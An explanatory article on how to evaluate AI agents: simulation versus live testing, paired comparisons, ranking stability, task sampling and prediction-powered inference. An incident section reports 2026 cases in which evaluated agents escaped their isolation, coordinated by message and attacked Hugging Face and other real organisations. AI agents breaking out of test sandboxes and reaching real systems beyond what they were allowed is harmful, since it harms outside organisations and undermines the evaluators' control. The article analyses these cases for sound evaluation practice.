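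Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, infers from the 25% that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". This overstates the failure rate if the 25% covers only unassisted successes, because the other 75% would then include tasks that agents finished with help.

### What an incident shows

Logs of ordinary use mostly cover common tasks, while incident reports cover the rare cases in which something went badly wrong. In 2026, several of those cases happened during tests.

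In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with significant extra restrictions. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported.

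These tests were supposed to keep agents away from real systems, unlike AISI's planned runs on the open internet. Isolation was a condition of the test, like the tools or the time limit, but it failed. That also casts doubt on the results, because the score of an agent that can reach outside systems may reflect information or help that the evaluator didn't know it had.

A test environment's isolation can also fail, depending partly on the agent. An environment may contain one model for a year and fail to contain the next, so a clean record with weaker agents is poor evidence that it will contain a stronger one. Evaluators can check isolation separately, with its own success condition and count of attempts, and repeat the check whenever the model, the tools or the environment changes.

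One incident proves that a failure is possible, but estimating how often it happens also requires the number of occasions on which it could have happened. An agent's chance of joining an attack can't be calculated as 700 out of 1,200, or 58%, because the agents were communicating, so their decisions were not independent, and because that figure leaves out every similar evaluation in which nothing happened. If a developer had run 100 comparable evaluations with one incident, the upper end of the 95% interval for the incident rate would be about 5%. With one incident in 10,000 evaluations, it would be about 0.06%. AISI could report a rate for its live runs, 10 out of 122, because it had counted all of them.

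Incident counts can also be wrong, because an incident is counted only if somebody notices it. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, OpenAI might have found this out later or never.

Usage logs can supply some of the missing exposures. In its autonomy study, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls on its API and classified 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, the classifier can't always tell real use from testing, and Anthropic believes that many of the highest-risk groups of calls were evaluations, so a count of risky actions in deployment may include some that were simulated.

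For the returns agent, exposures are easy to count because the shop has a record of every refund. Incidents are harder to count because, although a customer whose refund never arrives will complain, a stranger who receives one by mistake probably won't. Two reported cases among 40,000 refunds would put the known rate at one in 20,000, but the true rate could be many times higher. The shop could estimate the true rate by having an employee check the identity behind each refund in a random sample. If the employee could reliably spot mistakes and found none in 3,000 checks, the shop could be 95% confident that fewer than one refund in 1,000 goes to the wrong person.

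## Checking one method against another and combining them

Suppose the shop has two success rates for its returns agent: 78% with simulated customers and a copy of the order database, and 64% with real customers and live systems. The 14-point gap could come from the customers, the database, the running conditions, the grader or a different mix of tasks. The shop can separate these causes with a paired comparison, running the same agent on the same tasks under both methods and comparing the results task by task.

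### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Using the same tasks rules out the task mix as a cause. Suppose 100 tasks give these results:

| | Passes with real customers | Fails with real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 62 | 16 |
| Fails in simulation | 2 | 20 |

If the two methods were equally hard, the 18 tasks with different results should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2 would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time (McNemar's test). Using the same tasks for both methods also makes the estimate of the gap more precise. Its standard error is 4.0 points, compared with 6.3 if each method had used its own sample of 100 tasks.

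How the changed results split between new passes and new failures is stronger evidence than how many results changed. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) repeated runs on two sets of coding tasks in *Benchmark Factory* and found that up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs. At that rate, two runs of the same simulation could differ on 17 of the shop's 100 tasks, but chance alone should produce about as many new passes as new failures.

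The shop can then change one thing at a time. The grader is the easiest place to start, because the shop can regrade the saved logs without rerunning the agent. Next, it can give the simulated test the same time limit as the live service, then replace the copied database with the real one, and finally replace the simulated customers with people.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments that each changed one condition. On PHMForge, a benchmark about predicting faults in industrial equipment, rewording the requests in the vaguer style of machine operators lowered the agent's success rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. Tests with only clear requests would therefore have badly overestimated how well the agent handles operators' requests. Removing the agent's specialist tools lowered the rate from 80.8% to 25%.

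Changing one condition at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Suppose the returns agent's success rate drops from 78% to 72% with real customers alone, and to 76% with the live database alone. These drops add up to 8 points, but with both changes the rate falls 14 points, to 64%. The other 6 points come from the combination, perhaps because real customers give up while a slow database responds. To detect this, an evaluator has to run all four combinations. SmartGridBench, an unpublished study that Patel and colleagues discuss, used a similar design to vary how the agent connected to its tools separately from how it organised its work. Changing how the agent organised its work raised its success rate from 43.2% to 55.5%, while a standardised connection only made the agent slower. A developer who had changed both at once could have credited the connection with the improvement.

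### What averages and rankings leave out

Equal averages can hide different results on individual tasks, as in the smart-glasses tests. Seshadri and colleagues compared agents' success with simulated customers to their success with real ones at each level of difficulty. This kind of comparison reveals some of these differences, but not those among tasks at the same level.

Rankings leave out even more. The usual way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties,

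ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. If two tests rank four agents identically except for swapping the top two, then Σ d² = 2 and ρ = 0.8.

A test can rank agents correctly while missing most of their failures, so a correct ranking doesn't show that the test detects failures reliably. Shahidi and colleagues made deliberately broken versions of a grader and used them to regrade the same attempts by four models at about 50 coding tasks. The working grader, which compared each patch with the one developers had merged, passed 64% to 73% of each model's attempts. One broken version, which was given only the agent's account of its work and not the code, passed 90% to 96%. Its average scores still put all five pairs of models that the researchers compared in the expected order.

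Matching results on individual tasks are stronger evidence that two methods agree than matching averages or rankings. If the task results match for every agent, then the averages, the rankings and any boundary fitted to those tasks must match too. This check also takes more work, because each task needs repeated runs.

### Predictive validity and hidden tests

Predictive validity is how well results on one test predict results in the setting that matters. Patel and colleagues define it more narrowly as the correlation between agents' ranks on the test's own tasks and their ranks on tasks outside it. Their main example is a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, which Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*.

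In the planning track, teams could change how the agent planned its work, and in the execution track, they could change how it carried out a fixed plan. Every entry used the same language model. The public leaderboard used 11 tasks, and the hidden test used 11 new ones about types of equipment that the public tasks didn't cover. Although 149 teams registered, the hidden test covered only the best public entry from each team with a usable score.

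| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, the ranking held up fairly well, although the average fell by 11.3 points. In execution, the average hardly moved, but there was no sign that the public ranking predicted the hidden one. The public leader fell from 72.7 to 45.5, and two teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6. An organiser who compared only the averages would have wrongly trusted the public ranking more in execution than in planning.

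The retrospective concludes that public execution scores contain no information about hidden performance, but 13 entries are too few to support that. Patel and colleagues give a 95% interval for the correlation of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 and call the result only suggestive. The interval excludes a strong positive correlation, but the new equipment may not be the reason. With only 11 tasks, each task is worth 9 points. Suppose the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, and each team's chance of success was the same on every task. Luck would add a standard deviation of about 15 points to each score, so even scores on two tests drawn from the same pool would have a correlation of only about 0.3.

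Regression to the mean may also explain part of the drop in planning, because the hidden test used each team's best public entry.

The final ranking depended on how the organisers combined the scores. They gave execution 60% of the weight and planning 40%, and the top two teams finished 0.2 points apart. Equal weights would have swapped them. The official winner came first in only 44% of 80 combinations of the track weights and the scale of one minor component.

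### A score that rewards stable rankings

Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by a score that penalises instability:

score = α × (average) − β × (spread of ranks) − γ × (spread of task scores)

The average comes from the original test. The spread of ranks is the standard deviation of the agent's rank across three further tests, which use held-out tasks, other kinds of equipment, and altered versions of the original tasks. The spread of task scores is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the agent's scores on individual tasks. Researchers would choose the weights α, β and γ so that the resulting ranking of agents best matches their ranking on the harder tests.

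Nobody has fitted these weights or tested the score, and the researchers have not settled on its form. They have set conditions under which they would publish their position as refuted. One is that the original ranking correlates at 0.85 or more with the new rankings on at least two of the three further tests.

The formula has some problems. An agent that comes last on every test gets no penalty for instability, because its rank never changes. If tasks are graded only as pass or fail, the spread of task scores is 0 for an agent that passes less than 25% of them and 1 for one that passes between 25% and 75%, so improving from 20% to 30% could lower an agent's score. The score also uses results from the harder tests to predict the order of agents on those same tests, so a fair trial would need new tasks. All three tests come from one family of benchmarks, and the researchers acknowledge that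 they have no data linking the rankings to results in deployment.

For now, reporting both the correlations and how each agent's success rate changes on new tasks would be more useful than combining them into a single score, which would make it harder to see which of the two had changed.

### Testing a benchmark on models it wasn't built with

Shahidi and colleagues tested their benchmarks on new models as well as new tasks. Their system, developed at Meta, uses an agent to build coding benchmarks from a company's own merged code changes. It revises each benchmark until models of known relative strength score in the expected order, usually with at least 5 percentage points between tiers, so an accepted benchmark is bound to rank those models correctly.

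For an independent check, the researchers froze five accepted benchmarks, drew new tasks, and made two comparisons that had played no part in building them:

| Comparison | Success rates | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 60.5% and 65.8% | 5.3 points (1.6 to 8.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 at low and high effort | 54.4% and 60.6% | 6.2 points (2.2 to 10.2) |

They had predicted both directions. Nine of the ten comparisons within individual benchmarks also went in the predicted direction, and the exception was based on four tasks.

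This is good evidence that the benchmarks can detect moderate differences between models they weren't built around. The GPT result is less secure than the other because GPT-5.5 was the grader and may have favoured its own work. GPT-5.4 also failed to produce any output more often than GPT-5.5. When the researchers counted only tasks on which both models produced a patch, the difference shrank to 3.9 points.

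The success rates are less reliable than the agents' ranking. On the two sets of tasks with repeated runs, a grader from another model family ranked the agents identically but scored them about 11.5 points higher. Engineers checked 58 verdicts and judged five wrong, all of them false fails on tasks whose descriptions left out details the grader expected. A fault like this can lower every model's success rate without changing the ranking.

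### Choosing a small set of tasks

Paired comparisons and repeated runs are expensive, so evaluators often want to use only part of a benchmark. *Evaluating More with Less* compares 14 ways of choosing the tasks, using recorded results from ten benchmarks. The method that best estimated an agent's success rate was poor at finding its failures, and vice versa.

Category partition was the best method overall for estimating success rates. It sorts tasks by features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether it includes an error message, then takes one task from each category in turn. Using a fifth of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it typically came within 1.8 percentage points of an agent's score on the full suite, compared with 3.3 for random selection. But it did worse than random selection on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, where its typical error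 was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2.

To find failures, the researchers had a language model rate each task on five aspects of difficulty and chose the hardest ones. In SWE-bench Verified, the 100 tasks rated hardest typically exposed 53 failures, while 100 random tasks exposed about 27. Estimating the success rate from the hardest tasks gave an error of 25.8 points. Importance weighting can't correct this estimate, because the easier tasks had no chance of being selected.

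The advantage of hard tasks in finding failures is much smaller per dollar, because they cost more to run. On SWE-bench Verified, the hardest tasks cost about $80 per agent and yield about 66 failures per $100, while random tasks cost about $45 and yield about 61. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar suite in several programming languages, the hardest tasks yield about 43 failures per $100 and random tasks about 51. Choosing hard tasks makes more sense when the number of runs is limited than when money is.

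Another advantage of random selection for estimating rates is that the evaluator can calculate a standard error. The usual formula doesn't apply to category partition because it always picks the same tasks. All these methods aim to reproduce the score on the full benchmark, so they also reproduce any gap between that score and success in deployment.

### Correcting a large simulation with a few real runs

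A shop that can afford 1,000 simulated tasks but only 100 real ones can combine them using prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It takes the success rate from the large simulated sample and subtracts the simulation's average error, which it measures on the tasks run both ways:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − y)

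Here f is the simulated result and y is the real one, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. N is the number of tasks run only in simulation, and n is the number of separate tasks run both in simulation and for real.

Suppose the returns agent passes 78% of the 1,000 simulated tasks and the 100 pairs come out as in the earlier table. The simulation is too generous on 16 tasks and too harsh on 2, so its average error is 14 points and the estimate is 78 − 14 = 64%. The standard error is

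SE = √( Var(f)/N + Var(f − y)/n )

The variance of the simulated results is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716, and the variance of the errors is 0.18 − 0.14² = 0.1604. The standard error is therefore √(0.0001716 + 0.001604), or 4.2 points. The 100 real runs alone would give the same estimate of 64% with a standard error of 4.8 points, so adding the simulation reduces the standard error about as much as 30 more real runs would.

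Now suppose that 21 tasks pass only in simulation and 7 only in reality. The average error is still 14 points and the estimate is still 64%, but the standard error rises to 5.3, so the shop would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulation. With a 14-point gap, this simple correction stops helping once the simulated and real results differ on more than about 23 of the 100 tasks.

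A tuned version avoids this problem by giving the simulation less weight when it predicts poorly. As Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out, it starts from the success rate in the real runs and adjusts it:

estimate = real rate + λ × (simulated rate on the N tasks − simulated rate on the n pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. The best value depends on how closely the simulated and real results vary together. It is 0.64 for the first set of pairs and 0.38 for the second.

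| Pass only in simulation / only in reality | Correlation | Real runs alone | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 2 | 0.61 | 4.8 points | 4.2 points | 3.9 points |
| 21 / 7 | 0.36 | 4.8 points | 5.3 points | 4.5 points |

So when agreement is weak, the simulated data is useless for the simple correction but still helps the tuned one a little. In practice, the shop would have to estimate λ from the same 100 pairs, which makes the gain less certain.

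Chen, Guo and Li give a rule of thumb for planning such a study. With a very large simulated sample, the tuned method cuts the number of real runs needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.61 would cut it by about 37%, and one of 0.36 by only about 13%. More simulations can't make up for poor agreement. Even with unlimited simulated tasks, the standard error of the simple correction in the first example would fall only from 4.2 points to 4.0.

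### Applications to robots

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used the simple correction with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects. The researchers paired 60 real tests with simulated versions and added hundreds of simulation-only tests. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real tests needed by just over 25%. For a more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. Both reductions are smaller than the rule of thumb suggests, probably because the rule assumes the tuned correction and the researchers used stricter confidence intervals designed for small samples.

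They also found a case where the method didn't help. The general policy had been tested from four starting positions, one of which was harder than the others in simulation and in reality. Without that position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulation saved nothing. The simulation could distinguish the hard position from the easy ones, but it couldn't predict which objects the robot would drop at the easy ones. An evaluator should therefore measure how well simulation and reality agree across the range of tasks that matters, because a few obviously hard tasks can make a simulator look more informative than it is.

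The method also requires the paired tasks and the simulated-only tasks to come from the same mix. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took most of the simulated objects from a separate online collection, after removing shapes with no real counterpart. If the two sets differ in difficulty, the correction won't remove the resulting error. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimator to delicate robot tasks, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

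The human studies of τ-bench collected paired results that could support a similar correction for language-model agents. But the method estimates an average success rate, so to find the difficulty at which agents start to fail, an evaluator would have to correct each band of difficulty separately. If the shop's 1,000 simulated tasks and 100 pairs were split equally among three bands, the standard error would rise from 4.2 points to about 7.3 in each, assuming similar success rates and agreement.

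### Which evidence suits which question

| Question | Suitable evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is better? | The same tasks, budget and grader for every agent, then a check that the order holds on new tasks | The success rates may all be too high or too low |
| How does the agent fail? | A failure search or a set of hard tasks, followed by log reading and variants of each failed task | The share of failed tests is not a failure rate |
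| How often does it fail? | A random sample of tasks from the intended use, or a large simulation corrected with real runs | Rare failures may not appear, and the average doesn't show where failures occur |
| Is it ready for release? | A search for severe failures, then enough trials in the intended setting to show that the failure rate is below a limit set in advance | The result applies only while the agent and its use stay the same |

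Someone deciding on a release also needs to know the false clearance risk, the share of tasks passed in simulation that fail in reality, because an average can hide it. In the first set of pairs, this risk was 21% (16 of 78 tasks). In the second set it was 27%, although the estimated success rate was 64% in both.

For any of these uses, readers need to know how the evaluator produced the result. Patel and colleagues want developers who submit an agent to a leaderboard to declare how it is organised, how it reasons and retrieves information, and how its answers are checked. They also ask for the variation between runs, the hardware and the raw logs. A report of a failure boundary should state:

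- the model, harness, tools and settings, with the limits on time, tokens and attempts
- where the tasks came from, how the evaluator chose them, and which condition varied
- the success rate that defines the boundary
- whether the environment and the people were real or simulated
- what counted as success, and how often the grader was wrong in a checked sample
- how the evaluator counted cheating, crashes, human help and unclear outcomes
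- the number of tasks and attempts, the uncertainty, and whether the boundary lies inside the tested range

A fuller statement of the result might read: "With one attempt and a limit of 30 steps, the agent completed half of six-item returns (95% interval for this 50% boundary: five to eight items). We tested it on 400 requests sampled from last year's returns, with one to twelve items each, using simulated customers and a copy of the database. We counted crashes as failures and gave no human help. Staff rechecked 100 failed attempts and found that the grader had passed four of them." The shorter claim "The agent can handle returns of up to six items" omits nearly all of this.
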